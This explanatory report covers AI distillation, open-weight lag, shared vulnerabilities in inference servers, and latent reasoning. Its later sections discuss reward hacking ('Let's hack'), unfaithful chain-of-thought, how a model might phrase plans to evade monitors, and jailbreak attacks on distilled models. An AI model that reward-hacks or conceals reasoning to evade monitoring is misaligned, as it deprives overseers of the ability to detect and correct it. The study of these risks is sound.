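DeepSeek is also trying to move to Chinese chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips already run finished models well but struggle with training. In June a Huawei-led team said it had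 used about 1,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The main phase of training is much harder, because tens of thousands of chips may have to exchange data for weeks and recover from failures. Huxiu expects no clear result before 2027.

### How far behind open-weight models are

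The time it takes open-weight models to catch up with closed ones is a more direct measure of access. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights came out. R1 was 130 days behind, counting from the announcement of o1. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December.

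These figures are for the day of release, when an open model compares best with closed ones. By 3 December the closed models had improved and nobody had released a better open one, so the lag had grown from 64 days to 93.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI compares models on its capabilities index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares them on METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

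| Estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, time horizons | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters for the argument about copying. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, uses equally good methods and grows at the same rate. It will lag by the time the leader takes to increase its effective compute tenfold. That is about 7 months if effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and 10 to 11 months if it grows 13- or 14-fold, the two rates that follow from the earlier estimates.

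If copying gave followers no special advantage, a tenfold gap in compute would produce a lag of about 8 to 10 months. A 4-month lag would mean that the gap in effective compute was only about two- to fourfold. Either followers make up much of the difference, or their public benchmark scores overstate their ability because they have trained for those kinds of questions. Results on private benchmarks suggest that the second explanation accounts for a good part of the discrepancy, though the estimate covers only 17 benchmarks and the actual difference in compute varies by company.

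These figures compare publicly available models. Leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer. The lag behind public models still matters for misuse, because it is roughly how long defenders have between seeing a dangerous capability in a commercial product and facing people who can download a model with that capability and remove its safeguards. On present evidence, that lag is between three and ten months.

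Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires the memory of 18 H100s. A company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that hardware, but most individuals could not.

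## Distillation from leading models and the weaknesses it spreads

R1 is too large for the memory of eight H100s, but DeepSeek also released smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, a method called distillation. One of them has 32 billion weights, fits on a single H100 and scores within ten points of R1 on a hard science test. Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up, but many models are then trained on the answers of the same few models, and a flaw in one of those few can turn up in every model trained on its answers.

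### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose the teacher is completing "it was too" in the sentence about the trophy, and gives "big" a probability of 70%, "large" 25% and "wide" 4%. The student learns from this one position that "large" would also have done. A company with ordinary customer access to a rival's model usually sees only the word that the model wrote. Most of what developers now call distillation is training on written answers, as Epoch AI notes, and it goes like this:

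1. The developer collects questions that call for the skill it wants.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer throws away wrong or unreadable answers, where it can recognise them.
4. The student trains on the rest by predicting each next token, as it did earlier with web pages.

DeepSeek's students learned from about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Training on a token takes the usual 6 FLOP for every weight in use, and writing one takes about 2. For the student with 32 billion weights, generating the data and training on it once therefore took about

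2 × 37 billion × 4 billion + 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about a three-thousandth of R1's training compute. Ten H100s at full rated speed could do it in just over a day. But the comparison leaves out the main phase of the student's training. DeepSeek started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had already learned language and many facts.

Distillation takes little compute because the teacher model has already found the solutions. During its reinforcement learning, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers and learned from a single reward for each whole answer. A student model is given a finished solution, so it has a correct next step to imitate at each of the solution's 5,000 tokens.

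| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH, like AIME, is a set of mathematics problems. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. On GPQA, the largest student in the table achieves 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest achieves 19%.

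### Why the savings vary, and where they stop

Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary model would need several times as much compute in its main training phase to match these students on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much to match them on MATH. One likely reason for the difference is that a small model can learn how to work through a problem from a few billion tokens, but GPQA also requires facts that the model must already have stored in its weights. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably distilled, are also weak on tests of factual recall. Developers also tend to choose training examples that resemble the tests they care about.

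Broader comparisons show smaller savings, measured in units that are hard to combine. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer weights than the full-size versions, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

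A student model doesn't pass the frontier by imitation alone, because its training rewards it for writing what the teacher would have written, even when the teacher is wrong. A developer can push it further with reinforcement learning, but then needs training problems, software and chips. The student also starts late, because nobody can distil a model until its owner offers it to somebody, and a leading company can keep its best model to itself or sell it only to customers it trusts. Distillation therefore weakens limits on who has access to advanced AI far more than it raises any limit on how capable AI can become.

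### The dispute over Claude

DeepSeek owned the teacher model in the R1 example, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using its model Claude as a teacher without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. OpenAI made a similar allegation about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month, according to Just Security.

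Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers against a marking scheme so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The alleged scale then grew. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that in June Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic put the figure for May to July at 151 million. Either the traffic surged that summer or Anthropic had traced more of it to Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the September figures, which cover different lengths of time.

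| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million in three months |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure listed |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million in three months |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |

Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, has suggested that an exchange might be about 10,000 tokens long. On that guess, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 130 billion tokens, over 30 times what DeepSeek used to train R1's student models, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion. The February allegations are therefore much better evidence that Claude helped MiniMax than that Claude explains DeepSeek's success, although a small number of well-chosen grades could help more than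 their length suggests. This conclusion doesn't extend to the July figure for DeepSeek, which works out to over 860,000 exchanges a day.

Anthropic argues that people wrongly take the fast progress of Chinese companies as proof that export controls don't work, when that progress depends in significant part on American models. It adds that distilling on this scale also takes advanced chips. The claim about dependence on American models is plausible for several of the companies, but Anthropic supports export controls and competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check the account data behind its attributions. It's also impossible to tell from the number of exchanges and accounts how much distillation improved the resulting models.

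The American government took Anthropic's side. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

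The advisory gives poor evidence that DeepSeek's original V3 and R1 owed their efficiency to distilling American models. It lists a dozen such models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train the two. Most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025 as well. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, were available in time. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, which could explain why some of the newer models are listed.

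China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day as groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies on these grounds.

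### What developers and governments have done

The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Governments have made less use of the law. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, noted in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

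Anthropic has concentrated on hiding Claude's reasoning, the part that distillers want most. In Anthropic's own test, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The second model failed 44% more tasks, though the summaries were evidently still useful for training.

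Anthropic's new customers can no longer edit conversation history to extract a model's hidden reasoning, and two filters block other attempts to get it, such as asking for a translation. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the data distillers collect has fallen by 90–99%. Anthropic has also turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic.

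Anthropic warns that distillers can move to a model with weaker protection. They can also download an open-weight model and use it as the teacher. No company can cut off someone running R1 or Kimi K3 on their own chips, and that person can see the probability the model gives every possible next token. Because open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading ones, blocking access to Claude delays distillers more than it stops them.

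### Safeguards that students don't inherit

Anthropic's main safety concern is that student models approach the frontier without comparable safeguards. Some of those safeguards are outside the model, in the form of filters on the company's servers and staff who close accounts, so a student trained on Claude's answers doesn't inherit them. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests as Claude does, but only if the training data contains refusals, and a company paying for useful answers has an incentive to leave them out. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the cyberattack skills of leading American models.

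Training data can also pass on traits that nobody meant to copy. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. The training raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. In another version, the first model had become malicious after training on insecure computer code. Models trained on its numbers also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

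The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights, or nearly the same. A short calculation shows why. Suppose both begin with identical weights, and the teacher's extra training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any input then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Comparing that direction with the teacher's own change gives

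Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. With different starting weights, the student has a different *J* and the guarantee no longer holds. Sharing an architecture isn't enough, because developers normally start each model from different random weights.

So a hidden trait in Claude is unlikely to reach a Chinese model in this way. The risk is greater when a company trains a new version of its model on an older version's outputs, or when many people customise the same open-weight model and then train on each other's data. In those cases, reading the data would not reveal the problem. Faults that are visible in the teacher's answers, such as a common factual error or a bad reasoning habit, can pass to any student model.

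### When the best choice for each is worse for all

A developer with few chips usually gets a better model by copying a strong teacher than by training on its own data. If all such developers do this, they may be worse off as a group. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described the general problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using the example of firms that compete to hire from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own staff or an algorithm available to every firm. The algorithm is more accurate than any firm's staff, but it makes the same mistakes for every firm that uses it.

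In a simplified example with invented numbers, two firms each hire one person, in random order, and one of the applicants is outstanding. The algorithm identifies her 70% of the time, and each firm's staff would identify her 50% of the time, independently of the other's. A firm whose algorithm or staff misses her hires someone else.

| Choice | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm does |
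|---|---|---|
| Both use their staff | 37.5% | 75% |
| One uses the algorithm | 52.5% with the algorithm, 32.5% without | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 70% |

Each firm has a better chance with the algorithm, whether the other firm lacks it (52.5% against 37.5%) or has it (35% against 32.5%). So both adopt it, and both end up with a lower chance than when neither had it, because the second firm to choose no longer independently assesses an applicant whom the first one missed.

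*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how shared model errors affect applicants. If five lenders each wrongly reject an applicant 10% of the time, all five reject her once in 100,000 times when their errors are independent, but once in ten times when they use the same model.

Retraining the model with different random numbers can help when a mistake came from chance in training, but not when it came from a gap in the shared data. If a group makes up one person in a thousand, a random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from it, and every model trained on that data may then fail the whole group. With 5,000 people, the chance is 0.7%.

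The hiring model only partly applies to AI developers. Firms in the model lose because they compete for one person, while two chatbots with the same fault can serve different customers. Monoculture also isn't always bad for the people being judged. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Peng and Garg in which it helped applicants find suitable matches, though it made outcomes more variable for some of them. The theory matters for AI safety mainly because it shows that extra systems give little protection when they fail together.

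### Counting the attacks that break a group of models

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured whether distillation makes models fail together under attack. Researchers usually report how often attacks succeed against one model, or how often an attack on one model also works on another. Someone with many targets would care more about how many different attacks it takes to break most of them. The paper defines

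systemic robustness = fewest distinct attacks that together break a share 1 − δ of the models ÷ number of models

With eight models and δ = 0, which requires breaking all of them, the score is 1/8 if a single attack works on every model and 1 if each model needs its own attack. The score is also 1 if no set of attacks breaks the required share of models. Finding the smallest set that does would take far too long, so the team searched for one attack that broke as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest. This method can overestimate the number of attacks needed but never underestimate it.

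The team first tried the measure on groups of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Groups with more varied designs and training scored higher. When 20 varied programs then trained on one teacher's labels for 240,000 images, they became easier to break as a group, although each alone was about as hard to break as before.

The team trained existing language models on reasoning text from R1, and then on text from Claude Opus. The table gives the number of attacks needed to break every model in a group, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

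| Group | Original models | After R1 | After R1 and Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Systemic robustness fell by 47% in the first group and 29% in the second. Most of the fall came after distillation from Opus in one group and from R1 in the other, so neither teacher was consistently worse. In a third group, of ten small models trained on R1's text, the score for breaking 85% of the models fell by 15%, while their average individual robustness fell by only 5.3%.

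These results fit the idea that students inherit shared weaknesses, but they don't establish that the shared teacher is the cause. Further training of almost any kind can weaken a model's safeguards. The team also counted a model as broken if it complied with a harmful request without any attack, so a group can score lower because its members have individually become less safe. The six models in the first group had no safety training to lose, but learning to answer questions properly could make them more likely to give a usable harmful answer. The study had no comparison group in which each model got the same amount of training from a different teacher. If such a group's score fell just as far, the shared teacher would not be the cause.

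Even after distillation, an attacker needed nearly four attacks to break all eight models in the more varied group, whereas one attack would break every model in a monoculture.

### Models that make the same mistakes without a common teacher

Leading models from rival companies also make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

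The correlations are less striking than they look. Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two models produced random forecasts that had nothing to do with each other or with the events, averaging 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the events happened, the outcomes would have a variance of 0.25, and the correlation between the two models' errors would be

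0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.86

Two useless, unrelated models would therefore show a higher correlation than any of Spiro's three pairs. Real forecasts contain some information about the outcomes, which lowers the correlation expected by chance, but a correlation of 0.77 can't by itself show that models share a flaw.

Spiro's data contain a better sign of a shared error. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which covers more than 350 models, avoids the problem with outcomes. On one set of four-option test questions, when two models both got the answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Larger and more accurate models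 had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Much of this similarity probably comes from public data that every developer uses. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors from before ChatGPT came out followed much the same pattern across five topics as the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87, though five topics are very few). The models may have learned these biases from what people wrote. If so, stopping distillation would leave most of the shared errors in place. Distillation adds to the similarity, but nobody has measured how much for the leading models.

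Models may also be similar because they are good. Suppose ten hospitals can either each build their own system, which fails in 5% of cases, or all use copies of a better one that fails in 1%. The copies cause a fifth as many failures in total, so for most purposes they are the better choice. But they all fail on the same 1% of cases, while ten independent systems would almost never all fail at once. Copying is therefore most dangerous where safety depends on one system catching another's mistakes, as when a developer checks one AI model's work with another. It is also most dangerous where an attacker can search for cases that cause failures and use them against every copy on the same day.

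Accuracy and variety don't always conflict. The most varied group of digit-recognition programs was also the most accurate, at 99.2%. But variety costs far more among leading language models, because each independent model needs its own large training run and data. The scarcer chips are, the fewer developers can pay for that, and the more will build on somebody else's model. Correcting a fault in the teacher model later doesn't fix the students already trained from it. Each student's developer has to find and repair the fault separately, and no one can recall downloaded copies.

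## Copied inference code and reasoning that is not written out

Software can spread a flaw from one AI developer to many, as a teacher model can, but the copying is easier to trace because a copied file keeps its wording and sometimes includes the name of the project it came from. In November 2025, the security company Oligo Security described a dangerous flaw it had found in six programs for running models. Some of the programs had the flaw because their developers had copied code from others. Developers can also run models more cheaply by having them reason without writing the reasoning down. This might one day create a different shared weakness, because every developer who adopted it would lose the safety check of reading that reasoning.

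### The flaw in six inference servers

An inference server is the program that runs a finished model for its users. It loads the weights onto the chips, processes many users' requests together and manages their key-value caches. If a model is too big for one chip, the server divides it among several. Popular inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang are free, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can also use years of other people's efficiency work. Large companies use them too. Oligo's list of SGLang's adopters, taken from the project's own page, includes xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure.

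The parts of an inference server may run on different machines and send each other messages. The affected projects sent these messages through ZeroMQ, a fast messaging library, and packed them in pickle, a standard Python format. Pickled data can include instructions that the receiving program carries out as it unpacks the data. This is safe between programs that trust each other, but the affected servers did not check who had sent a message, so an outsider who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

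Oligo first noticed the problem in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with its Llama models. It then found nearly identical code in other projects and called the pattern ShadowMQ. SGLang's version of the file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its Max Server.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* goes beyond its evidence in attributing the whole chain to one project copying another's code. The note at the top of SGLang's file leaves little doubt about the file's origin, but Oligo gives no comparable evidence for Meta or Nvidia. They could have made the mistake independently, because ZeroMQ's Python library had a built-in function for receiving pickled messages, with little warning in the documentation. Oligo adds that coding assistants such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, safe or not.

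| Project | Date | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that carries only data |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | May 2025 | Added a check on who sent each message |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Left the old engine as it was; the new default engine is unaffected |
| Max Server (Modular) | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data-only format |
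| SGLang | No full fix | Made incomplete repairs |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | No fix | None |

Meta released a repaired version 11 days after Oligo reported the flaw, according to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*. Oligo counts vLLM as fixed too, but NIST's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, says that the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine. The repair would have been difficult, the engine was already off by default, and the flaw affected only models split across several machines, which they thought was uncommon. They told anyone still running it that way to secure their network. GCVE's *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM* (2025), an entry in another public database, now lists version 0.10.0 as the first without the flaw.

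Experts disagreed about how serious the flaws were. Meta rated its own flaw 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk rated it 9.3. Oligo reports a rating of 9.3 for Nvidia's flaw, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reports 8.8. Some of the flaws also exposed fewer users than one might expect from those ratings. Max Server was vulnerable only when an experimental feature was on, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail* (2025), and GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) describes an attacker who already has local access to Nvidia's server.

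Oligo warned that an attacker could steal models and passwords, move to other machines, or use the chips to mine cryptocurrency. It found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers, but did not say how many of those ran vulnerable code. Oligo demonstrated attacks on Nvidia's and Modular's software but reported no real break-in that used the flaw.

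### Repairing shared code

When projects share software, one repair can help all of them. After Oligo's first report, the maintainers of ZeroMQ's Python library added a clear warning and rewrote their examples to show a safer method, which should help every project that follows them. Popular software also attracts more people looking for faults. An engineer can replace a few lines of code and test whether the flaw is gone, which is far harder with a weakness spread across billions of weights.

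However, projects that use a shared library get its fixes when they update, whereas a fix to vLLM does not change a file that SGLang's developers have already copied. They have to notice the problem and fix their own version. They also have to find every other place where they used the same method, which SGLang's later history suggests is harder.

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published four notices covering 13 flaws in SGLang between March and July 2026. At least six involved pickle. The March notice described the ShadowMQ pattern in two more parts of the program, and version 0.5.10 fixed them. The May notice, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), reported three more flaws. No fix was available, and the maintainers had not replied. The mid-July notice, *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization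 vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), reported the pattern in another part, which also had no fix available. The maintainers had begun moving to a safer format, but SGLang still used pickle by default when CERT/CC published six more flaws on 30 July. One of the six could let an outsider copy a model's weights.

Stealing a closed model's weights would remove much of the protection that its high training cost provides. A flaw in a popular server makes such a theft more likely, since an attacker can try the same method on many companies. A simple defence for operators is to keep the server's internal connections off public networks, as CERT/CC recommended each time.

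Other projects have made the same mistake more recently. LMCache is an add-on that speeds up inference servers such as vLLM by storing and sharing their caches. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported on 7 October that LMCache also unpacked pickled messages from unknown senders. The first affected version came out in October 2025, a year after Meta's repair. Other machines can reach the vulnerable part only if an operator opens it to the network, as the project's own example setup does. There is no evidence that LMCache's developers copied the code from anyone. The repair was fast this time, and by 16 October OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed version 0.5.6 as unaffected.

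In November 2026 an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) does not identify the flaw, which may be unrelated to pickle. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. NEAR AI runs models inside protected hardware that is meant to hide users' data even from the company. SGLang was running inside that hardware, so for one day the intruder could also have read requests there. NEAR AI repaired all its servers and reported the flaw to SGLang.

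### How a model can reason without words

Better inference servers make each token cheaper. Running a model could also cost less if it wrote fewer tokens, for example by no longer putting its reasoning into words.

When a language model reasons in text, each pass through its layers ends with a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The model uses the hidden state to choose one token, and the next pass starts from that token. Everything else in the hidden state has to be worked out again or fetched through attention. In *Coconut*, short for "chain of continuous thought", the model skips the choice of token and feeds the hidden state straight back in:

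written reasoning: next input = numbers that stand for the chosen token

hidden reasoning: next input = last hidden state

A hidden state can hold far more information than a token. The smallest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token carries at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. Its hidden state has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. No network could use all of those bits reliably, but even a small fraction of them exceeds what a token can carry.

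Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a method developed at Meta that lets a model reason in hidden steps instead of words, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They argued that most words in a written chain of reasoning are there to make it read fluently, yet the model uses nearly as much compute on each of them as on the few that need real planning. Each hidden step still takes a full pass through the network, so Coconut saves compute only if the model needs fewer passes.

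Hidden reasoning can also keep several options open. Suppose a puzzle has two possible moves at each of three steps, making eight routes. A written solution has to follow one route and turn back if it fails. A hidden state can represent several routes at once and gradually drop the bad ones. Hao and colleagues found signs of this when they interrupted the hidden reasoning and made the model continue in words.

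The team trained GPT-2 to do this in stages. The model first learned from ordinary worked solutions. The team then replaced the first written step with hidden states, then the first two steps, and so on, and scored the model only on the remaining text. The hidden states had to help predict the text that followed, but they didn't have to reproduce the missing steps.

They tested the method on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a network of statements, and on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

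| Test | Accuracy, written reasoning | Accuracy, Coconut | Tokens, written reasoning | Tokens, Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49.4 | 14.2 |
| GSM8K | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25.0 | 8.2 |

Coconut used about a third as many tokens on both tests, but it was better only on the puzzles. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests this is because choosing a token commits the model to a single path, which risks an early mistake but allows precise calculation. If the model still represents both 12 and 13 as possible results, it has a poor starting point for the next multiplication.

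Training is the larger obstacle to using Coconut in a leading model. Coconut has to calculate each hidden state before the next, so six hidden states require seven passes in a row. This loses some of the training speed that transformers gained over LSTMs.

A related design repeats some of the model's layers before it chooses each token. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that has two layers at the start, four in the middle and two at the end. It can run the middle four as often as needed. With 32 repeats, a token passes through

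2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers

The model's scores on reasoning tests rose, sometimes dramatically, as it repeated the layers more often. With the added repeats, it did about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights but used the memory of a much smaller one. So repeating layers saves memory and written tokens, but not necessarily compute.

Both experiments show that hidden reasoning can work in small models, but they are weak evidence that it would make a leading model cheaper to run.

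### Readable reasoning as a safety check

Hidden reasoning would also make AI harder to supervise. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning gives developers an unusual chance to catch a model that intends to misbehave. A second AI system can read the reasoning as the model writes it and block a suspicious action or pass it to a person. In tests, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored.

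The argument is that a transformer can take only a limited number of steps in one pass, so on a hard enough task it has to write down intermediate results and use them as working memory. Because it learned from human text, it normally writes them in language that people can follow. If the most dangerous actions need long planning, some of that planning should therefore appear in text.

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could remove it. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does little to keep a model's reasoning readable. Training the reasoning to look safe may be worse, since the model could learn to leave out whatever the training penalises. A design like Coconut removes the written reasoning altogether.

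Written reasoning is already an incomplete record of what a model computes. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models questions that included hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

This is strong evidence that clean-looking reasoning doesn't prove a model is safe. It is weaker evidence against Korbak and colleagues' main argument, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. A model should fail at a task that needs written steps if it leaves them out. But it could write the harmless part of a plan and work out the rest internally, and Korbak and colleagues accept that some serious harms may not need much reasoning.

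An imperfect monitor can still be useful. If it has an independent 30% chance of catching each harmful action, a model that takes ten such actions has a 97% chance of being caught at least once. But if the model has learned to phrase its plans in a way that the monitor misses, the chances are no longer independent, and all ten actions could get through. The same phrasing might also work at every company that uses a similar monitor.

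Models are also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning, which weakens the check even if nobody changes the architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says that this progress already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. But it found that training can make written reasoning more informative, including in models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. Nobody yet knows how well the improvement survives further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor. The method also needs text, and no monitor can use written reasoning that adds no information beyond the prompt.

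### Whether one developer's switch would force others to follow

If hidden reasoning worked as well in large models as Coconut did on ProsQA, a company could answer about 3.5 times as many questions with the same chips. Its rivals would have to adopt the method, charge more or accept lower profits. This pressure would be greatest while chips are scarce, so a limit on compute could encourage AI with less readable reasoning.

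Developers face incentives like those of the two firms that adopt the same hiring algorithm. A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable bears the whole extra cost, while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a disaster. Each developer might prefer that nobody switch to unwritten reasoning, but still switch once a rival did. A published method would spread quickly, as DeepSeek's did, although a developer would probably have to train a new model to use it.

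This is a prediction about incentives, and Coconut's results on mathematics are a reason to doubt that the savings would be so large. Mathematics and programming are among the main uses of reasoning models, so developers would have little reason to adopt a method that uses less compute but is less accurate at them. Readable reasoning also has commercial value because it helps engineers find out why a model failed. A developer might mix hidden steps with written ones, and Korbak and colleagues suggest studying how much a monitor could still follow in such designs.

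No public evidence shows that any leading model in use in early December 2026 reasons mainly in hidden vectors. R1 writes its reasoning as text, and so does Claude Opus 4.8, whose reasoning Anthropic has been trying to keep from distillers. Companies publish little about the design of their closed models, so outsiders can't rule out that one of these models already uses hidden steps. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider the loss of readable reasoning before adopting a new architecture, and disclose their decision in the safety document published with the model. Outsiders would then learn of a switch to hidden reasoning, but only if the developer volunteered the information.

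## Compute thresholds and agreed limits on AI development

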